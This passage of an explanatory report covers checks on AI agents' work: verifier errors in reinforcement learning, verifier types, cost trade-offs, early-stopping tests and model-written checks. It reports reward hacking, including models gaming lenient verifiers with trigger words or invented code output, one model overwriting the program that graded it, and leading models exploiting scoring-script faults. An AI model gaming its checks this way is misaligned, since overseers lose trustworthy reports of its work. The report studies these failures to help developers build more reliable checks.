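| None (untrained model) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of all correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers that contain a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
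| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false rejections did little harm here because the models could avoid the symbol and still solve the problem. In an extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector with repeated words. Both also learned arithmetic, but more slowly. A model needs some way around the fault to learn like this, so it can learn nothing about a topic if the verifier rejects every answer on it.

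Systematic false acceptances were much worse. When the verifier accepted answers within a tolerance, the false acceptance rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50 of 500. Almost every attempt then earned the same reward, so the models stopped improving. Accepting answers that contained the word "Certainly" had a similar effect, because a model can add the word to a correct solution. When the trigger was "python", however, the models learned to write Python-like code and invent its output, since they could not run it. Training rewarded this habit until the models could hardly solve any problem.

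The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance so that it covered only answers above the right one, or only answers below it. The verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. The researchers suggest that a one-sided tolerance pushes the model towards answers that are consistently too high or too low. A refund script that accepts any amount from $30 to $80 has the same kind of fault and could teach the agent to overpay.

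Whether a model learns to exploit a fault also depends on what the model already writes. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned almost as if the verifier were correct. The fault also has to produce a pass reliably. When "python" triggered a pass only half the time, models did not exploit it, presumably because correct answers received more reward.

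Using a correct verifier in one of every ten steps largely prevented the stalled learning, but preventing the collapse with "python" required using it in every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct reasoning.

These were artificial faults in simple arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi describe a less alarming case with real, incomplete unit tests. Training on these tests inflated the reward but did not change accuracy on other problems. Incorrect solutions that passed the tests did not become more common over 800 steps.

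*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) found that models did exploit real faults in another setting. The models wrote programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification. Their reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because they satisfied weak specifications without solving the intended problem. For example, a refund function that always returns 0 would have a valid proof that it meets the specification "refund no more than was paid", even though it never refunds anything. After Tan removed tasks with such weaknesses and let models revise their work using the verifier's messages, the share of verified programs rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. These figures come from a different set of tasks, so they do not measure how much of the earlier gain was genuine.

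### Rule-based and model-based verifiers

A rule-based verifier for mathematics extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, using text rules or algebra software. It often rejects correct answers written in an unfamiliar form. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three such verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They found that over 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but that on a difficult dataset the verifiers accepted only 78% of the correct answers. The verifiers rejected a larger share of correct answers as the models being graded became stronger.

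Xu and colleagues used two language models to recheck 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected, and 38.5% were classified as correct by both models. A manual review of 200 answers from that 38.5% found that 199 were correct. The verifier most often rejected correct answers because of differences in language, formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not a value for *β*.

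A model-based verifier can recognise that two differently written answers are equal, but it also accepts some wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500 in which a rule-based verifier had 10.4% false rejections and no false acceptances, while a language model had 16.2% false rejections and 33.6% false acceptances. Some false acceptances are easy to trigger. In one study, a judge passed answers consisting only of a phrase such as "Thought Process:", and after a model was trained with that judge, 94.26% of its outputs were that phrase.

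Gupta and Joshi caution that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on what it tests and who built it. Unit tests are also rule-based, but they often accept incorrect programs because they cover too few cases. One model-based verifier, by contrast, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

For complicated answers, the choice of verifier can determine whether training works. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) studied problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. The researchers collected cases where math-verify, a rule-based verifier, disagreed with OpenAI's o3 model. Two people judged each case, and the researchers kept the 168 on which both people agreed. The human judgment matched o3 in 94.05% of these cases and math-verify in 5.95%.

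These percentages are a poor guide to how often math-verify is wrong in general, because the sample contains only cases where the two disagreed, so one of them had to be wrong. The sample does show that rule-based verifiers can err in both directions. Math-verify's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejected 70 answers and wrongly accepted 88, although the balance reflects how the researchers chose the cases.

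Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three verifiers on two datasets. DeepScaleR consists mostly of competition problems with short answers, while the Principia Collection contains only mathematical objects. The last two columns give average accuracy across several benchmarks. The untrained model scored 13.31%.

| Verifier | Agreement with people, 168 cases | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
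|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify (rules) | 5.95% | 28.67% | 16.30% |
| general-verifier (small model) | 82.74% | 29.93% | 9.54% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (large model) | 95.24% | 30.45% | 31.80% |

The verifier made little difference for short answers but a large difference for complicated ones. The small model agreed with people far more often than the rules did, yet the model trained with it ended up worse than before training. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even slight imperfections in a verifier can ruin training. Egashira and colleagues' results suggest, more specifically, that the trained model found an answer the verifier wrongly accepts, but the published results do not test this. The large model also had an advantage because the researchers had used it to produce the Principia Collection's reference answers.

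### Reviewing only the rejected answers

Rule-based verifiers for mathematics are usually right when they accept an answer, so Xu and colleagues proposed reviewing only the rejections. They use TinyV, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which receives the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and can change the reward from 0 to 1.

Across four benchmarks, TinyV raised average accuracy after training from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It added about 6% to the cost of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. Xu and colleagues built this benchmark from problems whose answers are hard to verify, and they chose training problems on which the rule-based verifier had rejected correct answers, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary problems.

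This design can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false rejection rate *β* but may raise the false acceptance rate *α*. Suppose the rules reject 20% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones. If the reviewer then accepts 90% of the wrongly rejected answers and 5% of the wrong ones, *β* falls to 2% and *α* rises to 5%. The factor 1 − *α* − *β* improves from 0.80 to 0.93. But if the wrong answers it accepts have something in common, the model may learn to produce more of them. Xu and colleagues do not report TinyV's false acceptance rate.

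In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a reviewer to estimate *β* instead, by sending it a random sample of the rejections, and then correct the training update. One version gives each accepted attempt a weight of *β* and each rejected attempt *β* − 1. On average, correct attempts then have a weight of 0 and incorrect ones a weight of −(1 − *α* − *β*), so the update points in the right direction without an estimate of *α*. The weights have to replace the advantages, because if the developer only rescaled the rewards, normalizing by the group's mean and standard deviation would cancel the correction.

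Gupta and Joshi report that, with real verifiers, correcting a rule-based reward yields gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over leaving it uncorrected. The correction relies on the same assumption as the shrinking factor, and it failed in a study where the reference answers contained the model's own typical mistakes.

### From mathematics to agents

The comparisons of rule-based and model-based verifiers, the TinyV results, and the experiments by Egashira and colleagues all come from mathematics. Tan, like Rad and colleagues, trained models to write programs. Tan's models could revise their work over several turns, which is closer to how an agent works, but each task was still to write a single program. Gupta and Joshi found no study of how verifier errors affect the training of agents that use tools over many steps. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

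The calculation for a group of attempts also applies to agents, because it uses only the rewards. The tolerance for random errors is less likely to apply, because checks on agents' work often make systematic errors, as with the dependency cache and the tests that require an undocumented function name. An agent that cannot guess the name may never earn a reward. Long tasks probably make this worse, because when an agent rarely succeeds, each correct attempt that a check rejects is a larger share of its successes.

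Agents can also reach parts of the system that a model answering a maths question cannot. In one study in the survey, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded its code. After training, it exploited this in 99.9% of attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. In an audit of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks, the models exploited faults in the scoring scripts at rates from 0% to 22.3%. Better protection of the scripts reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. The audit involved no training, so it does not show how much more often agents would exploit such faults if rewarded for it.

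Because a verifier's error rates can change as the model learns, Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's own attempts at the start and end of training. They also recommend tracking a more reliable score alongside the reward. For the refund agent, a developer could have a person regularly review a sample of runs. If the reward keeps rising but the share of correct refunds does not, the agent is probably learning to exploit the script's mistakes.

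## Weighing fidelity against cost

Developers could have avoided many of the wrong verdicts described so far with a better check, but a better check usually takes more resources. These go into writing the check, running it, examining its false alarms (correct work that it rejects), and maintaining it when the task or the software changes.

### The four costs

The table compares six kinds of check. Environment replay means repeating an agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the system and inspecting the result. The entries are rough judgments based on how each check works.

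| Check | Writing | Running | Examining false alarms | Maintaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Low, since the tool's fields are known | Very low | Low, since the error names the field | Update when the tool's fields change |
| Linting | None for ready-made rules, moderate for project rules | Low | Often high | Update when the project's rules or structure change |
| Contracts | Moderate to high, since someone has to define terms such as "verified" | Very low, apart from database lookups | Depends on the definitions | Update when the policy or the tools change |
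| Test suites | High | Low to high | High, since the code or the test may be wrong | Update when the required behaviour or the dependencies change |
| Environment replay | High | High | Moderate, since the fault may lie in the copy | Keep the copy in step with the real system |
| LLM judge | Low for the instructions, high for comparing verdicts with people's | Moderate, since every verdict needs a model call | High, since the reasons may be unclear | Compare with people again when the model changes |

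Some of these entries have been measured. For example, a typical OSWorld evaluation took two hours of work, and ContrAgent took 0.16 milliseconds to check a call. *Think Before You Act* (2026) estimates that LLM judges cost $0.0127 to $0.0231 per task with commercial models and $0.0020 to $0.0040 with open-weight ones. A decision model, which returns a verdict without generating text, cost $0.0003 to $0.0017.

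More expensive checks are not always proportionally better. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, found that a model call costs about a hundred times as much as a rule-based tool, which runs locally for a fraction of a cent per citation. Running the model as an agent multiplied the cost by another 2.2 to 4.4 without a matching gain.

A person's time can cost far more than any of this. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study in industry, a developer needs 10 to 20 minutes to examine one alarm from a static analyser. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that a false alarm rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless actions. At 15 minutes each, examining them would take 2,500 hours.

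Replacing an LLM judge with a program saves the judge's fee on every evaluation, but the program may be unable to decide the condition properly. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) sets these two effects against each other. Let *N* be the number of evaluations in a period, *q* the share that programs take over, and *c* the judge's fee. Let *f* be the share of the automated evaluations that concern conditions a program should not decide, and *L* the average loss from each of those. Then:

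net saving = *Nq*(*c* − *fL*) − cost of writing the programs and rechecking them when conditions change

If the judge costs $0.02 per evaluation and each wrongly automated evaluation costs the shop $5 on average, automation loses money once *f*, the share of automated evaluations that were wrongly automated, exceeds 0.4%. With a judge this cheap, automation saves money only if mistakes about which conditions a program can decide are rare.

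### A worked comparison

Suppose the refund agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 100 are wrong. A cheap check costs $0.001 per run, catches 50% of the wrong runs and rejects 2% of the correct ones. A costly check costs $0.10, catches 90% and rejects 5%. The shop can use either check alone or combine them in two ways:

- **Both must pass.** The costly check examines every run that the cheap check passes, and the shop rejects a run if either check fails it.
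- **Both must reject.** The costly check examines only the runs that the cheap check rejects, and the shop rejects a run only if both checks fail it.

The calculation assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that among wrong runs, and also among correct runs, one check's verdict does not help predict the other's.

If a run must pass both checks, the cheap check catches 50 wrong runs and the costly one catches 90% of the other 50, for a total of 95. The cheap check also rejects 18 correct runs, and the costly one rejects 5% of the remaining 882, for a total of about 62. Running the costly check 932 times costs $93.20.

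| Arrangement | Wrong runs caught | False alarms | Cost of running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | 50 | 18 | $1 |
| Costly check alone | 90 | 45 | $100 |
| Both must pass | 95 | about 62 | about $94 |
| Both must reject | 45 | about 1 | about $8 |

Running the cheap check first saves only about $6 compared with running the costly check alone, because the cheap check rejects few runs. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that stopping at the first rejection changes how many checks run but never which work is accepted, even if the checks' errors are related.

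The best arrangement depends on what happens after a run is accepted or rejected. Suppose a person reviews every rejected run for $10 (15 minutes at $40 an hour) and always finds the right answer. The next table adds this cost and the loss from each wrong run that is accepted.

| Arrangement | Total if a missed error costs $10 | Total at $30 | Total at $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check alone | $1,181 | $2,181 | $5,681 |
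| Costly check alone | $1,550 | $1,750 | $2,450 |
| Both must pass | $1,715 | $1,815 | $2,165 |
| Both must reject | $1,017 | $2,117 | $5,967 |

Sending a run to a person only when both checks reject it is cheapest if a missed error costs less than about $22, because a person then examines only 46 runs, 45 of which are wrong. Sending a run to a person when either check rejects it is cheapest if a missed error costs more than about $43, as the $50 overpayment on order A17 does. Between these amounts, using the more expensive check alone is cheapest. The fees for running the checks hardly matter, since the most expensive arrangement costs $100 to run, while having a person examine the runs it rejects costs over $1,300.

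The cheap check alone is the best choice when rejections cost almost nothing to handle and a missed error does little harm. This is often true while an agent is still working, because the agent can respond to a rejection itself and a later check may catch what this one misses. If examining a rejection were free, the cheap check alone would have the lowest total cost as long as a missed error cost less than about $2.

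When errors are rare, it is better to reject a run only if both checks reject it. If only 10 of the 1,000 runs were wrong, the costly check alone would reject about 59 runs, of which 9 would be wrong. If both checks had to reject, the shop would reject five or six runs, and only about one of them would be correct. *HALLMARK* similarly concludes that model-based verification of citations is useful mainly where errors are common or where a person reviews the rejections.

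In the study of static-analysis alarms, a model examined only what an analyser had already flagged. The best method removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms while keeping most of the real ones. Across the methods tested, examining an alarm took 2.1 to 109.5 seconds and cost $0.0011 to $0.12.

### When errors overlap

Two checks often make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence or the same interpretation of the policy. For example, if a check and an LLM judge both use the agent's closing message, both can accept a false claim that a refund was issued.

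The table shows the example's results if the two checks' errors overlap as much as possible, so that the costly check catches every wrong run the cheap check catches and repeats all of its false alarms.

| Arrangement | Caught, independent | Caught, overlapping | False alarms, independent | False alarms, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must pass | 95 | 90 | about 62 | 45 |
| Both must reject | 45 | 50 | about 1 | 18 |

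If the checks overlap fully, combining them either way gives the same verdicts as using one of them alone. If rejection requires both checks to reject, the shop pays for the costly check and still gets all 18 of the cheap check's false alarms. If acceptance requires both to pass, the cheap check catches nothing that the costly one would miss.

Estimating the overlap requires knowing which work is wrong. Wu and colleagues calculate it for the 877 SWE-bench patches discussed earlier. Of these, 68 failed the projects' other tests, 260 were flagged by a comparison with the reference patch, and 45 were in both groups. If the two methods had flagged patches at random, about 20 would be in both.

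Two good checks both flag wrong work more often than correct work, so their rejections overlap more than chance predicts even if their errors are independent. This excess therefore does not show that the methods miss the same errors. In the refund example, the independent checks agree on about 46 rejections, while random flagging would give only 9. The patch data show that the methods complement each other, since 23 patches failed only the tests and the comparison alone flagged 215.

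*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) tested a related assumption on models that answer questions instead of checking work. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap model, answered 1,319 grade-school maths questions and rated its confidence in a separate call. When its confidence was low, the question went to the more expensive GPT-6.1 Sol. Together, the two models answered 97.95% of the questions correctly. Sol alone answered 97.88% correctly and cost more than twice as much.

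A forecast of 98.92%, based on Sol's overall accuracy, was too high because Sol was less accurate on the questions that Luna passed on. A developer who combines two checks can make the same mistake by assuming that a costly check that catches 90% of errors overall will also catch 90% of the errors that the cheap check misses. Those errors may be harder to catch, so the developer should measure the costly check on the runs where the cheap one missed them.

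### When to run each check

Böckeler's later article, *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), divides the controls around a coding agent into two types. Computational controls, such as linters, type checkers and tests, run on an ordinary processor in milliseconds to seconds and give reliable results. Inferential controls, such as reviews by a language model, are slower, more expensive and less consistent, but can judge meaning.

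Böckeler recommends running each check as early as its speed and cost allow, because early faults are cheaper to fix:

- **On each edit or before merging:** linters, fast tests and a basic review by a model.
- **After merging:** the fast checks again, together with slower ones such as mutation testing and a broader review.
- **Continuously or periodically:** searches for unused code, reviews of test quality and scans for outdated dependencies, since these problems build up gradually.

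The refund agent needs a different schedule because it cannot take back a payment as easily as a coding agent can revise a file. The schema and contract checks should run before every refund call. The scoring script should run before a new version of the agent is released, and a person can review a sample of live runs every week. Jarmak points out that a check placed after an irreversible action can only record the result.

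Running a check on less of the work also saves time, but it may miss faults elsewhere. Jarmak gives the example of a check that tests only the files an agent changed. If one of those files defines data that other parts of the project use, a fault may appear in a file the check skips. A developer can run the narrow check on each edit and the full check before merging.

Like Anthropic, Jarmak suggests giving each problem to the simplest mechanism that can decide it. Jarmak adds a step between the LLM judge and the person, in which an agent examines long sequences of actions. This order is a design convention, and nobody has measured whether it is best.

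Böckeler finds that computational controls reliably catch duplicate code and missing test coverage, while models partly catch redundant tests and overcomplicated solutions. Neither reliably detects when an agent has misunderstood its instructions, so adding more checks of either kind may not reduce the need for human review.

### Stopping repeated runs early

Testing a new version of an agent can require many runs, and these often cost far more than the check itself. *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March 2026, estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000 if a complex run costs $5 to $15.

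Its main remedy is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far. Suppose the shop requires a 90% success rate and wants to detect a drop to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing an adequate agent and a 10% risk of passing one that has dropped. The test then works as follows:

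1. Start with a total of 0.
2. After a successful run, add ln(0.80/0.90), which is −0.118. After a failed run, add ln(0.20/0.10), which is 0.693.
3. If the total is at or below ln(0.10/0.95), which is −2.25, stop and pass the agent.
4. If the total is at or above ln(0.90/0.05), which is 2.89, stop and fail the agent.
5. Otherwise, run the agent again.

An agent passes after 20 runs if it never fails and is rejected after 5 if it always fails. A single early failure raises the number of runs needed to pass to 26. The shop has to set these limits beforehand, because the 5% and 10% risks would no longer hold if it watched the success rate and stopped when it liked the result.

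In the experiment, the test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100, which cut the average cost by 77.6%, from $0.287 to $0.064. Both costs are low because the runs were very short. The experiment covered four models and three kinds of task, with 25 repetitions of each of the ten combinations tested.

Every run passed, so the experiment shows how quickly the test accepts a perfect agent but not whether it detects a worse one. The saving would also be smaller in less clear cases. By the report's formulas, testing an agent with a true success rate of exactly 90% or 80% would take about 54 runs on average.

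*AgentAssay* also compares details of each run, such as the tools used and the length of the output, to find changes that don't affect the success rate. It reports detecting changes in 86% of comparisons. But the experiment did not plant any known changes, so the figure does not show how many of the detections were real or important.

The report's headline saving of 100% comes from reusing stored traces. A developer who writes a new contract can apply it to last month's traces without paying for any model calls. Testing a new version of the agent still requires new runs, because that version has no traces yet.

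Fewer runs may also be too few to show whether an agent meets a requirement. If an agent passes 45 of 50 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from about 79% to 96%, so it is unclear whether the agent meets a requirement of 85%. With 180 passes in 200 runs, the interval starts just above 85%, so the agent meets the requirement.

### Reporting four results together

A check can look good on one measure because it performs badly on another. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed that evaluations report four results together: how much incorrect work the check caught, how much correct work it kept, how many cases it left unresolved, and how much it cost.

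Filters meant to remove faulty patches can also discard correct ones, as two studies show. One study counted how often the top-ranked patch from ten program-repair tools was correct, with and without filtering. A filter called PATCH-SIM reduced the count from 176 to 127 because it discarded correct patches along with faulty ones. Another filter, PRISM, raised the count to 185 and reduced the number of patches a person had to inspect from 609 to 537. In the other study, filtering with model-written tests raised the share of accepted patches that were correct to 47.8%, but discarded 80% of all correct patches.

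Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the results after each stage of checking. In the refund example, the cheap check catches 50 wrong runs and rejects 18 correct ones for $1. Adding the costly check to the runs that passed catches another 45 wrong runs and rejects 44 more correct ones for $93. A reader who saw only the final total of 95 wrong runs caught would not know that the second stage rejects about as many correct runs as wrong ones.

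Counting unresolved cases separately keeps a check from looking better than it is. If the costly check timed out on 30 runs and the shop counted them as rejections, some of the timeouts would count as errors caught. Wu and colleagues have not tested their proposal, so nobody knows whether it would lead developers to choose better checks.

### Checks that models write

Language models can now write linters, contracts and tests in minutes, which seems to remove much of the work of building a faithful check. Böckeler agrees that coding agents greatly reduce the effort of making custom checks. A team may now find it worthwhile to have an agent write a check for a project rule that did not justify a day of a developer's time.

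But someone still has to verify that the checks are correct. SWE-CC has 823 model-written checkers, and engineers accepted about 87% of the ones they reviewed. If that rate holds for the full set, roughly 100 checkers are faulty, and finding them requires reviewing all 823.

Tests are especially risky when a model writes both the code and the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 programming tasks in which patches that passed model-written tests were then run against tests the models had not seen. Of those patches, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (21.8%) and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o (33.0%) failed the unseen tests.

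The models then revised their patches using the results of the model-written tests. More patches passed those tests, but the share that failed the hidden tests rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. These models are old, and newer ones probably write better tests, but Böckeler considers reliance on AI-written tests "not good enough yet".

Models can also help validate checks, for example by planting faults or writing alternative solutions. This reduces the work but doesn't settle what counts as correct. If a shop's refund policy does not mention shipping, a model can write one check that includes shipping in the refund and another that leaves it out, and both may pass every test the model writes for them. Someone at the shop has to decide which check is right, and decide again when the policy changes.
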